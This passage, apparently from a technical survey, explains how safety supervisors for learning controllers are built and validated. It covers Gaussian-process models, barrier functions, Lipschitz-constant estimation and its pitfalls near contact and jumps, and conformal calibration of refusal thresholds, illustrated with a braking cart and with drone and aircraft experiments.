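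Suppose this initial standard deviation is 0.5 m and the stopping distance has been measured exactly once, at 4 m/s. With a common kernel and a length scale of 1 m/s, the standard deviation is 0.05 m at 4.1 m/s, 0.24 m at 4.5 m/s and 0.50 m at 6 m/s, where the measurement barely reduces the uncertainty. Unless someone refits the kernel, these standard deviations depend only on the speeds at which measurements were taken, not on the distances measured. If the length scale is too long for the real brakes, the model is overconfident and the supervisor can miss unsafe actions. The kernel is therefore an assumption that data alone cannot replace, as the Lipschitz constant was.

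Berkenkamp and colleagues use a Gaussian process to enlarge the region in which a controller is safe. They assume that

- the dynamics and the policy are Lipschitz continuous,
- the real next state lies within β standard deviations of the predicted one, for all states and actions at once, with a chosen probability, and
- someone supplies a first policy that is safe in a small region.

They also need a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere, like the height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl. If every step from inside the region lowers this function, the system never leaves the region and eventually settles at the target. The algorithm checks this on a grid of states. For each state, it computes the highest value the function could have after the next step, given the model's uncertainty. That value must be below the current one by a margin large enough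 to cover the states between grid points. The algorithm then measures the outcome of the action with the most uncertain prediction, choosing only from actions whose worst outcome still lies in the region. If exploration reaches the edge, the current policy takes over as the backup. Each measurement narrows the uncertainty, so the region can grow.

The method was tested on a simulated pendulum that a weak motor had to keep upright. The initial model's mass was too low, and it left out friction. After 50 measurements the safe region was much larger and still lay within the true one, and the pendulum never fell. The theoretical value of β was too cautious to be practical, so the experiment used 2. This weakens the guarantee, which then holds for each state separately rather than for all states jointly. Two standard deviations cover about 95% of cases for a single quantity, so about 50 of 1,000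 grid states would be expected to fall outside that range.

### A recoverability check with Gaussian processes

Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, puts a Gaussian process into Bastani's check. The supervisor needs two things from the start. One is a linear backup policy. The other is an invariant set, a region around a resting state that the system never leaves while the backup policy is in control, whatever the disturbances. At each decision the supervisor does the following:

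1. Take the measured state and the known sensor noise as the starting distribution.
2. Predict the distribution of the state after the proposed action, then after each of up to N steps of the backup policy.
3. At each step, draw an ellipsoid that should contain the real state except for a small chosen risk.
4. Accept the action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and the last one lies entirely in the invariant set. Otherwise, let the backup policy act.

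The exact distribution after several steps has no simple formula, so the supervisor replaces it at each step with a normal distribution that has the same mean and spread. This avoids sampling, which would need about 46,000 simulated runs each time for a risk of 0.01% per decision. In a test that looked 20 steps ahead, the approximation was about 20 times as fast as sampling with only 5,000 runs.

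Goodall's Theorem 4.1 states that an action that passes this check leaves the system recoverable, up to the chosen risk, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. It rests on three assumptions:

- The dynamics and the backup policy are Lipschitz continuous.
- The Gaussian processes are well calibrated. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the real state stays within a fixed multiple of the predicted spread at every step and for every possible disturbance.
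- The true distributions are so close to normal that their skew and the weight of their tails do not matter.

A second theorem extends this to a whole run, provided the system starts in the invariant set, this set lies within the safe set, and the risks of the individual decisions add up to no more than the permitted total. At 0.01% per decision, a run of 1,000 decisions has a total risk of up to 10%.

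The third assumption is the weakest. Goodall tested it by sampling 5,000 states for each step. In the first of four tasks with obstacles, the distributions failed normality tests at 13 of 21 steps, and in the other three at 13 of 20. The deviations were small, and Goodall notes that the sampling method may have caused some of them. But with a risk of 0.01%, only about one state in 10,000 lies in the part of the distribution that matters, so 5,000 samples provide almost no information about it.

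The ellipsoids may also be too small. Goodall sizes them using the rule for a single variable, which gives 3.72 standard deviations for a risk of 0.01%. In four dimensions, an ellipsoid of that size leaves out about 0.8% of a normal distribution. The 0.01% figure still holds for crossing one straight boundary at one step, but these chances add up when the safe set has several sides and is checked over many steps.

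Goodall tested the supervisor on ten simulated tasks with five runs each. By the end of training it allowed no violations in any of them, after some early on, before the Gaussian processes had enough data. Constrained policy optimization, which learns the task and the safety limits together, was safe in 90 to 100% of cases. On a cart that had to balance a pole while moving at a set speed, safety greatly reduced the score. The supervised agent scored 31, compared with 152 for constrained policy optimization, which was safe in 98% of cases. The dynamic shield of Banerjee and colleagues scored 65 without violations, but it was given the exact dynamics and ran without noise.

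The hardest task was a one-legged hopping robot with 11 observed quantities. The supervisor refused every action, and the robot earned the full reward for staying upright and nothing for moving forward. Goodall attributes this to the backup policy and the small invariant set, and considers finding larger invariant sets for such robots an open problem. The researchers used the simulator's dynamics near the resting state to design the hopper's backup policy. So although the method is meant for unknown systems, it still requires a good deal of knowledge about how the system behaves near rest.

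### Checking one step instead of many

The error radius grows because the supervisor simulates a long backup run. A barrier function makes that run unnecessary. It is a function W of the state such that, from every state with W ≤ 0, some available action leads to another state with W ≤ 0. If none of these states is a violation, a system that starts in one of them can stay safe forever, and the supervisor only has to predict one step and check whether W ≤ 0 at the predicted state.

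For the cart, W can be the braking distance minus the distance to the wall, v²/4 − d. Coasting from 7 m at 4 m/s leads to 5 m, where W = 4 − 5 = −1, so the supervisor accepts. Coasting from 5 m at the same speed leads to 3 m, where W = 1, so it refuses. The formula replaces the simulated braking run, but writing it requires knowing the braking rate.

Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, construct W from recorded single steps. They assume that a Lipschitz constant L of the dynamics is known, though it need not be the smallest. With two state quantities, the recorded states form the corners of triangles that cover the region, and W is a flat surface over each triangle. At every corner x with recorded next state x⁺, W must satisfy

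W(x⁺) − γW(x) + bLc < 0.

Here γ is a nonnegative number the algorithm chooses for each triangle, b is the steepest slope of W, and c is the largest distance between corners, including differences in the recorded actions. If x is in the safe set, γW(x) is at most 0, so W(x⁺) must be negative and the next state is also safe. Outside the safe set, a large γ makes the condition easy to meet.

The term bLc accounts for the states between the corners. A state inside the triangle is a weighted average of the corners, and its next state is at most Lc away from the same average of the corners' next states. W changes by at most bLc over that distance. Checking the corners is therefore enough for the whole triangle, and the guarantee involves no probabilities.

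With the extra term, states on the boundary of the safe set must move strictly inwards. A cart with exactly its braking distance left stays on the boundary even under full braking, so the designer has to require more room, for example by assuming that the brakes deliver only 1.5 m/s². The boundary at 4 m/s is then 5.33 m from the wall, and a cart that brakes there at its full 2 m/s² has gained 0.58 m of slack after half a second. The drawback is that the supervisor prevents a cart from coasting to 5.2 m, even though it could still stop from there.

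Strong and colleagues tested only systems with two state variables. They used 441 recorded steps for a linear system, 10,201 for a nonlinear one with L = 4.05, and 9,261 for a system with a control input (21 actions in each of 441 states). In the nonlinear case the grid spacing was 0.02, so Lc was about 0.11. A grid of 441 states would have raised Lc to 0.57, more than a quarter of the width of the region. They also had the algorithm add points where needed, mostly near the boundary. For the linear system this took 453 steps, about as many as the regular grid.

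The supervisor can also check a single step by comparing the proposed action directly with recorded ones. If a similar action in a similar state led to x̄⁺, the new action leads to a state whose distance from x̄⁺ is at most L times the distance between the two state-action pairs. With half-second steps, L is about 1.35 for the cart. Suppose the log shows that coasting from 7 m at 4 m/s led to 5 m, and the agent now wants to coast from 6.9 m at 4.1 m/s. The distance between the pairs is 0.14, so the next state lies within 0.19 of the recorded one. The cart could stop from every state within that radius, so the supervisor accepts the action.

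*MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad, 2025) presents a filter of this kind for flexible aircraft wings. During training, a controller with a full model of the wing tests states and disturbances and stores the steps that keep every quantity within its limits. In operation, the filter needs neither the model nor a simulation. It blends the stored actions of neighbouring states and uses Lipschitz constants to bound the outcome.

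Blending works only under Kostelac and colleagues' assumptions that more of a control always pushes each state quantity in the same direction, and that each quantity has a simple upper and lower limit. An action between two safe ones then has an outcome between their outcomes, which is therefore also safe. Blending fails when there is an obstacle in the road, because steering left and steering right are both safe, but their average drives straight into it.

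The database must also leave out steps such as coasting from 5 m, which cause no violation themselves but lead to an unrecoverable state.

If no stored state is close enough, Kostelac and colleagues retrain the agent on the current state. They expect this to be rare because the training data covers the operating range densely. Their wing model advances in steps of a thousandth of a second, which leaves little time for retraining. Handing over to a backup policy, if there is one, would be safer.

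### How the need for data grows

Dense coverage quickly becomes impossible as the number of quantities rises. Suppose each quantity ranges from 0 to 1, L is 1, and the distance term Lb may be at most 0.05. A regular grid over n quantities then needs about (10√n)ⁿ measurements. That is 200 for two quantities, about 5,200 for three (enough for the cart's position, speed and acceleration), and 216 million for six. The seven-joint arm, with seven angles and seven controls, would need about 10²². Grids for checking a Lyapunov function grow in the same way. For barrier functions, Strong and colleagues add that dividing the space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, becomes difficult beyond six dimensions, although newer methods can handle up to 17.

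Gaussian processes need fewer measurements if the system is as smooth as the kernel assumes. Computing time limits them more, because it grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Goodall uses approximations that avoid this cubic growth but still expects difficulties above about 20 state variables. The 544-dimensional latent state in Nakamura and colleagues' experiment is far too large for any of these methods.

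Knuth and colleagues nevertheless used only 2,475 training points for their arm in a test without obstacles, because they covered just a narrow corridor around an expert's movements. The largest deviation there was 0.038, within the bound of 0.111. Such a corridor may be enough for a robot that repeats similar movements. Outside the corridor, the supervisor has no bound and must refuse actions, including many that would have been safe.

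## Estimating the Lipschitz constant and recognising systems that jump

Strong and colleagues think it is reasonable to treat the Lipschitz constant as known because many methods can estimate it from data. But none of these methods can guarantee that the estimate is high enough. If it is too low, the safety margin is too small and the supervisor misses unsafe actions.

The simplest method takes every pair of recorded inputs, divides the difference between their outputs by the distance between the inputs, and keeps the largest result. If the measurements are exact, this estimate never exceeds the true Lipschitz constant and is usually lower.

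### A steep region that the samples miss

Suppose the cart's deceleration rises steadily with brake pressure and reaches 2 m/s² at 80% of full pressure. Between 80 and 81%, the wheels lock and start to slide, which cuts the deceleration to 1 m/s², and it stays there at higher pressures. This drop covers only 1% of the pressure range, but it raises the smallest valid Lipschitz constant to 1 m/s² per percentage point.

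An engineer tests 200 pressures chosen at random. Each test has a 99% chance of missing the strip, so the chance that all 200 miss it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Tests on either side still show part of the drop. If the nearest tests are at 79.5% and 81.5%, the largest measured slope is 0.49, about half the true constant.

If the backup policy brakes at 81%, the supervisor, using a constant of 0.49, calculates a deceleration of at least 1.25 m/s², which would stop the cart from 4 m/s in 6.4 m. It therefore lets the cart come within 7 m of the wall at that speed. The cart needs 8 m to stop, so it crashes. Doubling the estimate as a precaution would give 0.99, which is still slightly too low. Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, avoid such safety factors because they are provably unreliable.

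If the deceleration dropped and recovered within the strip, tests on either side would not detect the change. More inputs also make a steep region easier to miss. A region that covers 10% of the range of each of six inputs fills only a millionth of the domain, and a million random tests would have a 37% chance of missing it.

*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) concludes that nobody can estimate an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant without sampling every possible input. Data can provide a lower confidence bound, which the true constant exceeds with a chosen probability, but a safety margin requires an upper bound. The paper suggests lowering the confidence until the estimate is more likely to exceed the constant, but this is a weak basis for a safety guarantee.

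### Extrapolating from the largest slopes

Knuth and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate how much steeper the function could be than any slope they measured:

1. Draw a batch of random pairs and record the largest slope in it.
2. Repeat this for many batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the recorded maxima. In this distribution, the probability that a batch's maximum is at most w is exp(−((γ − w)/α)^β) for w below γ, and 1 from γ upwards. The parameters α and β set its width and shape, and γ is the highest possible value.
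4. Check the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the fitted distribution with the recorded maxima. If the test rejects the fit at the 5% level, report failure.
5. Add an allowance for the uncertainty in γ. For 97.5% confidence, this is 1.96 times its standard error.

By a theorem, the distribution of the largest value in a batch can approach only one of three types as the batch grows. The reverse Weibull distribution is the only one with an upper limit, and when the values are slopes, that limit is the Lipschitz constant.

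For their system with two state variables, Knuth and colleagues estimated γ at 0.117 and added 0.0007. For the quadrotor, they estimated 0.205 from a million extra samples and added 0.011. Both fits passed the test easily, with p-values of 0.56 and 0.43.

But Knuth and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence level is valid only in the limit of infinitely large batches, which the theorem assumes. A high p-value means that the maxima are consistent with the fit, which can also happen when no batch includes points from a steep region. Suppose an engineer draws 100 batches of 100 pairs, or 20,000 points, and the steep region fills a millionth of the domain. There is a 98% chance that none of the points fall in it, in which case the 97.5% confidence applies only to the slopes in the rest of the domain.

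Chakrabarty and colleagues use all the slopes instead of only the largest in each batch. They replace each measured slope with a small smooth bump and add the bumps up, a method called kernel density estimation. Their estimate of the Lipschitz constant is the highest slope at which the resulting curve is still above a small threshold. Because the bumps extend beyond the measured slopes, the estimate can be higher than any slope in the data.

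They tested the method on five functions whose constants they knew, including one designed to defeat safety factors, and ran it 100 times in each setting. Every estimate was above the true constant, as a safety margin requires. With 100 data points, the average excess was 2 to 7% at a threshold of 0.01 and 3 to 15% at a threshold of 0.0001. These results are encouraging, but all five functions had only one input, and the method assumes that the data covers the steepest region. The accompanying theorem shows that the largest measured slope approaches the constant as the data grows, but does not prove that the smoothed estimate is above it.

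### How many samples an estimate needs

Chakrabarty and colleagues' theorem also implies that halving the permitted shortfall requires twice as many samples with one input and about 2,000 times as many with six inputs.

A better algorithm can't avoid this growth. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, prove a minimum for every possible method. They assume that the function has no jumps or kinks and that a number K limits how fast its slope changes. If each of d inputs has a range of length M, an estimate guaranteed to be within ε of the constant needs at least

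(MK / (20ε))ᵈ

exact measurements. When ε is 1% of MK, this comes to 25 measurements for two inputs, about 15,600 for six, and 6 billion for the seven angles and seven controls of a robot arm. The bound covers the worst function that fits the assumptions, and a real arm may be easier. However, the engineer would need to know that in advance.

### What noise does to the slopes

Measurement noise, by contrast, pushes the estimate up. Suppose an engineer starts the cart from exactly known positions but measures where it stops only to within 1 cm. If two starts 1 mm apart lead to stops 1 mm apart, the true slope is 1, but the measured stops can differ by 21 mm, which gives a slope of 21. If the starts are 0.5 mm apart, the slope can reach 41. If the engineer repeats the same start and gets two different readings, the distance between starts is zero and the slope is infinite. More data therefore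 makes the estimate worse, because the closest starts get closer together.

*Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control* (2017) subtracts an allowance from each difference in outputs before dividing. The right allowance is twice the largest possible measurement error, since both readings can be wrong. In the example, this leaves 21 − 20 = 1 mm, and the slope is 1 again. But the engineer has to know the size of the noise. In one experiment with exact data, a positive allowance cancelled every difference, and the method predicted the same output everywhere. A supervisor using that estimate would have no margin for distance from the data. If the allowance is too small, the constant becomes huge and the supervisor refuses nearly everything.

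As with the original estimate, no finite number of samples ensures that the corrected estimate is an upper bound on the true constant (*Lipschitz Interpolation*, 2023).

*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) corrects for noise in both the inputs and the outputs and gives a required sample size. With about 300 samples, there is a 95% chance that fewer than 1% of cases exceed the estimated slope. The estimate could still miss a steep region slightly smaller than the strip where the cart's wheels lock, no matter how steep that region is.

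To average out the noise, Huang and colleagues divide the domain into cells, fit a flat surface to the measurements in each one, and use the steepest slope as their estimate. This needs no noise bound, but it needs far more data. With two inputs, halving the error takes 4 times as many measurements if they are exact and more than 64 times as many if they are noisy.

### Contact, loss of grip and switches

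If the wheels locked at exactly 80% pressure, the deceleration would jump and no Lipschitz constant would exist. A relay that switches on at a set voltage and a foot hitting the ground have the same effect. The cart's collision with the wall is also a jump, but it has little effect on the margin because the supervisor only needs to predict the motion up to the first contact. A robot that walks or grasps has to make contact to do its job, so its supervisor must also predict the motion after contact.

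Contact also makes the model harder to learn. In *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) simulated throws of a 10 cm cube with three levels of contact stiffness and trained neural networks to predict its motion. On average, the cube sank up to 40 mm into the ground in the softest setting and 12 mm in the hardest. Real objects deform far less, so the experiment probably understates the problem.

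Networks trained on 5,000 throws in the hardest setting predicted motion across a third of a second less accurately than networks trained on 50 throws in the softest. Increasing the training set from 50 to 5,000 throws shrank the gap between errors on training throws and new throws more than 100-fold in the two softer settings, but less than 10-fold in the hardest. Parmar and colleagues attribute this to training, which tends to select the smoothest of the many networks that fit the same data, the wrong choice for modelling an impact.

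Jumps also affect the error bound, which uses the Lipschitz constant of the model's error. If the world jumps and the model is smooth, the error jumps too. A model that jumps in slightly the wrong place has the same problem, because it is wrong by the full height of the jump between the predicted and actual locations.

The simulated contacts were steep but continuous, so a Lipschitz constant did exist. The ground pushed back with an acceleration of about k times the penetration depth, with k = 100 in the softest setting and 2,500 in the hardest. Over one time step of 6.7 milliseconds, an extra metre of depth would change the speed by about 0.7 m/s in the softest setting and 17 m/s in the hardest. With a constant of 17, the bound on an initial error of 0.1 mm grows to half a metre in three steps. The real error may be much smaller, but the supervisor has to use the bound. Sometimes the error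 does grow that much, as when two cubes land on one corner in nearly the same position and tip in opposite directions.

### Separate modes, local constants and larger margins

One remedy is to model the smooth motion and the jumps separately. *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data* (2020) separates the states where the system moves continuously from those where it jumps, and uses a different continuous function for each group. For a bouncing ball, the first function describes the motion in the air under gravity, and the second might reverse the ball's direction and reduce its speed by 20% at each bounce. Balls that land at 4.0 and 4.1 m/s then leave the ground at 3.2 and 3.28 m/s. The jump function has a Lipschitz constant of only 0.8, although the motion as a whole is discontinuous.

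*Learning Robust Hybrid Control Barrier Functions for Uncertain Systems* (2021) extends this to systems with an imperfect model. It defines one set of safe actions for the continuous motion and another for the jumps, and states conditions that the data for each must meet. The jumps are harder to cover because fewer records capture them. If a walking robot records its state 100 times a second and takes one step a second, only about one record in 100 captures a footfall.

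Using a separate function for each mode also requires knowing where the jumps occur. If the error radius crosses a boundary between modes, the supervisor must check the functions on both sides and accept the action only if both predictions are safe. The number of modes grows quickly with the number of contacts. A robot hand with ten possible contact points has up to 1,024 combinations of touching and not touching.

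*ContactNets* (2020) trains networks to learn the distance between two surfaces, which changes smoothly. The laws of contact produce the jump when that distance reaches zero, so the method doesn't need a list of modes. Parmar and colleagues point out that it still requires considerable knowledge of the objects' physical properties and covers only dry friction and impacts without a rebound.

When the function is steep only in places, the engineer can use a separate constant for each region. Below 80% brake pressure, a constant of 0.025 is enough for the cart, and only the narrow strip needs 1, so the margin stays small over most of the range. But the engineer has to find the strip first, and each extra constant is another estimate that could be too low. If 100 independent estimates each have a 97.5% chance of being high enough, there is only an 8% chance that all of them are.

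A larger constant can cover a steep slope but never a true jump, because the margin shrinks to nothing close to a data point while the jump keeps its full height. The bound needs an extra term J for the largest possible jump:

‖h(z₁) − h(z₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖z₁ − z₂‖ + J.

Collecting more data does not reduce J. If the supervisor allows for a drop of 1 m/s² anywhere, it treats a measured deceleration of 1.5 m/s² as 0.5 m/s². The cart then has to keep 16 m from the wall at 4 m/s, although it could stop in 5.3 m. Many of the resulting refusals are needless, so this remedy suits systems whose possible jumps are small.

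### Smoothness in a latent space

For a latent world model, an engineer can calculate an upper bound on the transition predictor's Lipschitz constant from the network's weights, provided the network is built from Lipschitz-continuous functions, as most are. The calculation requires no samples, and the bound can't be lower than the predictor's actual constant. But the bound only covers how fast the model's predictions change, and the margin depends on how fast the real outcomes change.

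A network of this kind has a finite Lipschitz constant whatever data it was trained on. Parmar and colleagues' networks were also smooth, although they were trained on data from cubes hitting the ground. Some common training techniques, such as weight decay, are meant to make a network smoother. An engineer who uses them to get a smaller constant may worsen the predictions at an impact while the calculated margin shrinks. *ContactNets* shows that even an accurate model of a jump can consist of smooth learned parts.

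Distances in a latent space also have no fixed physical meaning. Images of a block leaning just short of its tipping point and just beyond it look almost the same, so the encoder may give them nearly the same latent state, even though the first block falls back upright and the second falls over. A smooth predictor may place the outcome between the two, and would then miss that one of these nearby latent states is safe and the other leads to a violation.

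For a better test, the engineer encodes the recorded observations before and after each action and calculates slopes from these pairs instead of from the model's predictions. The largest slope can still underestimate the Lipschitz constant, for the same reasons as before. To turn this slope into a margin in metres, the engineer needs a second constant that relates latent distances to physical ones. If the encoder leaves out the cause of a hazard, two identical latent states can have different outcomes, which makes the slope between them infinite.

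### Checks that reveal a failed assumption

The most informative check is to measure the largest slope between pairs at smaller and smaller distances. The table lists these slopes for four versions of the cart's brakes, in m/s² per percentage point of pressure. The smooth brakes never lock, and the noisy measurements are of the same brakes, with errors of up to 0.05 m/s².

| Distance between pressures | Smooth brakes | Wheels lock between 80 and 81% | Wheels lock at exactly 80% | Smooth brakes, noisy measurements |
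|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 2 points | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 1 point | 0.025 | 1 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 points | 0.025 | 1 | 2 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 points | 0.025 | 1 | 4 | 0.43 |

If the slope levels off, a finite constant is plausible. If it keeps doubling as the distance halves, the cause is a jump or noise. The engineer can tell which by repeating the same test. With noise, repeated readings differ at any pressure. With a jump, repeated tests at 79.9% agree, as do those at 80.1%, but the two groups differ. The engineer can't distinguish a jump from a slope that is steep over less than the smallest distance tested, but neither leaves a usable margin.

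Random pairs of tests may never straddle the jump, so the engineer should place tests on both sides of every event that could cause a jump, such as wheels locking, a gripper touching an object or a relay switching. A few dozen tests between 75 and 85% pressure would reveal more about these brakes than several hundred across the whole range.

A poor statistical fit can also be a sign of a jump. Slopes across a jump have no upper limit, so with enough pairs of points near it, the reverse Weibull distribution should fail the goodness-of-fit test. Knuth and colleagues' algorithm also stops if the estimated Lipschitz constant of the model's error reaches 1 as the trusted domain grows. Either result is a reason to look for a jump rather than keep adjusting the settings until the test passes.

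Finally, the engineer can check the error bound on recordings not used in the estimate. If the measurements are exact, a single error above the bound proves that the constant is too low. If 300 independent recordings produce none, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar cases exceed the bound. The check should continue in operation, where the supervisor can compare each measured state with the predicted one. If the difference exceeds the error radius, the supervisor should hand control to the backup policy, and the operator should exclude that region from the trusted domain until someone finds the cause.

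## Setting the refusal threshold and measuring missed violations

A Lipschitz margin is valid only if its constant is large enough, which no amount of data can guarantee. Learned risk scores have a similar problem. Thananjeyan and colleagues, for example, refused actions with scores above 0.3, but we can't tell from that threshold how many unsafe actions get through. Conformal calibration uses examples to set a threshold that keeps the average miss rate below a chosen level, without requiring smooth dynamics or an accurate score.

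### Calibrating on held-out unsafe actions

Suppose the supervisor gives each action a danger score, such as a classifier's estimate of the probability that the action is unsafe. (A safety value works too, with its sign reversed.) The operator needs n unsafe actions that played no part in training and a target miss rate δ. The procedure is:

1. Score the n actions and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
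2. Let k be the whole part of δ(n + 1).
3. Take the k-th smallest score as the threshold and refuse every action that scores at or above it.

With n = 199 and δ = 0.02, δ(n + 1) is 4. If the four lowest-scoring unsafe actions have scores of 0.04, 0.11, 0.15 and 0.22, the supervisor refuses every action that scores 0.22 or more. A cut-off of 0.5 would have let all four through.

The proof adds the score of a new unsafe action to the n calibration scores. If the n + 1 actions are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any place in the sorted list. The supervisor misses the action only if its score is below the k-th smallest calibration score. Then at most k − 1 calibration scores are at or below the new one, so the new score is among the k lowest of the n + 1. This has probability at most k/(n + 1), which is at most δ.

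With fewer than 49 examples and a target of 2%, k is zero and there is no score to use as the threshold. Even using the lowest of 48 scores would only guarantee a miss rate of 1/49, or 2.04%. The operator can still reach the target by refusing more actions at random, but some of those will be safe. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) prove in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that any method that relies only on the order of the scores must refuse at least a share 1 − (n + 1)δ of safe actions. With 24 examples and a target of 2%, that is half of them.

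The proof makes no assumption about the quality of the score, but a poor score leads to more needless refusals. Luo and colleagues tested this on a robot gripper, using a neural network's predicted chance of success to warn of failed grasps. With a target miss rate of 5%, the system missed 5% of the failures and flagged 11% of the good grasps. With a target of 10%, it missed 10% and flagged 4%. When they replaced the predictions with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the bound, but the system flagged 90 to 95% of the good grasps.

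### What the guarantee leaves open

The 2% miss rate is an average over all the calibration sets the operator could have drawn. A set that happens to contain too few low-scoring hazards puts the threshold too high. With 199 examples and k = 4, the true miss rate exceeds 3% for about 15% of calibration sets and exceeds 4% for about 4% of them.

An operator who wants to be 95% confident that this particular supervisor misses at most 2% needs a stricter rule. Using the lowest calibration score as the threshold is enough if there are at least 149 examples, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 5%. Luo and colleagues' formula requires about 3,745 examples for the same guarantee, because it is based on Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose when the error rate is close to zero.

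The guarantee also applies only to the average miss rate across all kinds of hazard. Suppose 90% of the calibration hazards occurred on dry floors and 10% on wet ones. A supervisor that catches every dry-floor hazard but misses 20% of the wet-floor ones misses 2% overall, which meets the target. The operator can calibrate each kind separately, but then needs at least 49 examples of each, and someone has to know at run time which kind applies.

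Misses can also come in clusters. Luo and colleagues argue that clustering matters little to a single driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but it may matter to a company with a large fleet. If fog lowers the danger scores of all its cars, many warnings can fail at once.

The guarantee applies to a single proposed action. The latent shielding of He and colleagues keeps testing actions after a refusal until one passes. If ten unsafe proposals each have an independent 2% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 18%. The operator can avoid this added risk by handing control to the backup policy after the first refusal, or by calibrating on whole episodes instead of single actions.

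### Calibrated warnings for drivers, drones and test pilots

Luo and colleagues also calibrated a driver warning system that predicts the paths of nearby vehicles and scores how close they will come. They used two datasets of recorded driving scenes, with only about 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration. The miss rate, averaged across 100 random splits of the data, stayed within the bound. On one dataset, the system gave false alarms in well under 1% of safe cases.

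In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches simulated drone flights and stops each one when they judge it unsafe, and the system stores the state at that moment. It scores a new state by the squared distance to the nearest stored unsafe state minus the squared distance to the nearest safe one. Low scores mean danger here, so the threshold is set by counting from the other end of the sorted scores. Because unsafe examples were scarce, the researchers used all of them both to define the score and to set the threshold. They left each stored state out of the comparison when scoring it, and proved that the guarantee still holds.

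An alert at any point in a flight counts as a catch, so the guarantee covers whole flights. An alert counts even if it first comes in the state where the person would have stopped the flight, but it is useless if the drone can no longer avoid the obstacle by then. The person therefore has to stop flights early, or the researchers have to move the labels a few time steps earlier.

In one simulation, a drone's controller did not know about four obstacles and crashed in 52% of flights. The researchers calibrated the warning system on 25 crashes with a target miss rate, δ, of 20%, and none of 50 test flights with the system ended in a crash. They then repeated the data collection 20 times and used 500 test flights. If β is the share of flights that would become unsafe, failures without a warning should make up at most δβ of all flights, and the measured averages stayed below this limit. A designer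 can also use this formula to choose δ. For example, to keep failures without a warning below 5% of flights when β is 52%, δ must be at most 0.05/0.52, or 9.6%.

The researchers also tested a drone that steers by camera. One of them watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped the 45 that seemed likely to miss it. They split the flights at random 20 times, each time using 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights for fitting. The average rate of missed violations stayed below the target with every image representation they tried. However, each split left only 15 unsafe flights for testing. The same person labelled every flight, so the experiment measures agreement with one observer.

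*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) counts an alert only if it comes at least 0.25 seconds before the violation, because a test pilot needs time to abort a manoeuvre. In the simulation, the pilot pushes the rudder one way and then the other, for a second each. The violation is a sideways acceleration of 0.5 g or more, and the aircraft's exact parameters are unknown. A linear model predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead from the last three measurements, and the monitor compares this prediction with earlier safe and unsafe flights.

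The researchers built the monitor from ten datasets with 50 unsafe flights each and tested it on 500 flights. The average miss rate stayed below each target. The monitor gave fewer false alarms than versions without the prediction step, but no fewer than a simple rule that compared the predicted acceleration with the limit. That rule works only when someone can specify the limit.

In all of these tests, the calibration and test cases came from the same simulator, dataset or pool of flights, so the experimenters had largely ensured exchangeability. The results confirm that the method works when its assumption is true, but they don't show whether a real aircraft falls within the simulated range of parameters.

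### How a new policy or the supervisor itself breaks exchangeability

Calibration examples come from the policy in use when they were recorded. The earlier classifier, trained on a cart at 2 and 4 m/s, accepts coasting at 15 m and 8 m/s, although the cart needs 20 m. If a new policy drives at 8 m/s and often coasts at that distance, the supervisor may miss nearly all of its unsafe actions, even if it was calibrated on the old records to miss only 2%.

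Feldman and colleagues produced a milder version of this failure by changing where the drone started, and so which obstacles it was likely to hit. They calibrated for a miss rate of 5%. When a quarter of the starting positions in the collected data were on one side of the room, the miss rate stayed near 5% even if test flights started there much more often. When none were, the miss rate rose steadily with the share of test flights that started there. Whether the records included each hazard therefore mattered much more than the proportions of the hazards.

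If the distribution of unsafe actions changes only slightly, the average miss rate can rise only slightly. Let d be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Once the threshold is fixed, "the supervisor misses this action" is one such event, so its average probability rises by at most d. With a target miss rate of 5% and d = 0.1, the average miss rate is at most 15%. (The bound in Feldman and colleagues is looser, at about 23% for 25 examples.) In practice, nobody knows d for a policy that has not yet run.

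Supervision also changes the distribution. Feldman and colleagues compared four ways of protecting the drone that crashed in 52% of flights. Three of them use the learned danger region, and the fourth trains a safety critic instead. Each method had 25 recorded crashes to learn from, a target of 10%, and 50 test flights:

| Method | Flights that crashed |
|---|---|
| No protection | 52% |
| Original controller, with a switch to a backup when its plan enters the region | 14% |
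| Controller that must always avoid the region | 32% |
| Controller that pays a penalty for entering the region | 30% |
| Safety critic with a recovery policy | 50% |

If a controller always avoids the region where the warning system gives alerts, it can crash only outside that region, without an alert. The crashes moved to the corners of the obstacles. The more successful method keeps the original controller running until the first alert, so the calibration remains valid until then. After the alert, safety depends on the backup, which steers towards an earlier safe flight. The critic did poorly partly because it had little data, whereas Recovery RL, the method it comes from, used far more recorded violations.

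The researchers then tried the switching method on a real drone, after one of them reviewed 100 simulated flights and rejected 52. In 30 real flights, the drone flew higher over a table and no longer went through a ladder. But 30 flights are too few to confirm the intended 5% failure rate, because even at exactly that rate there is a 21% chance of seeing no failures.

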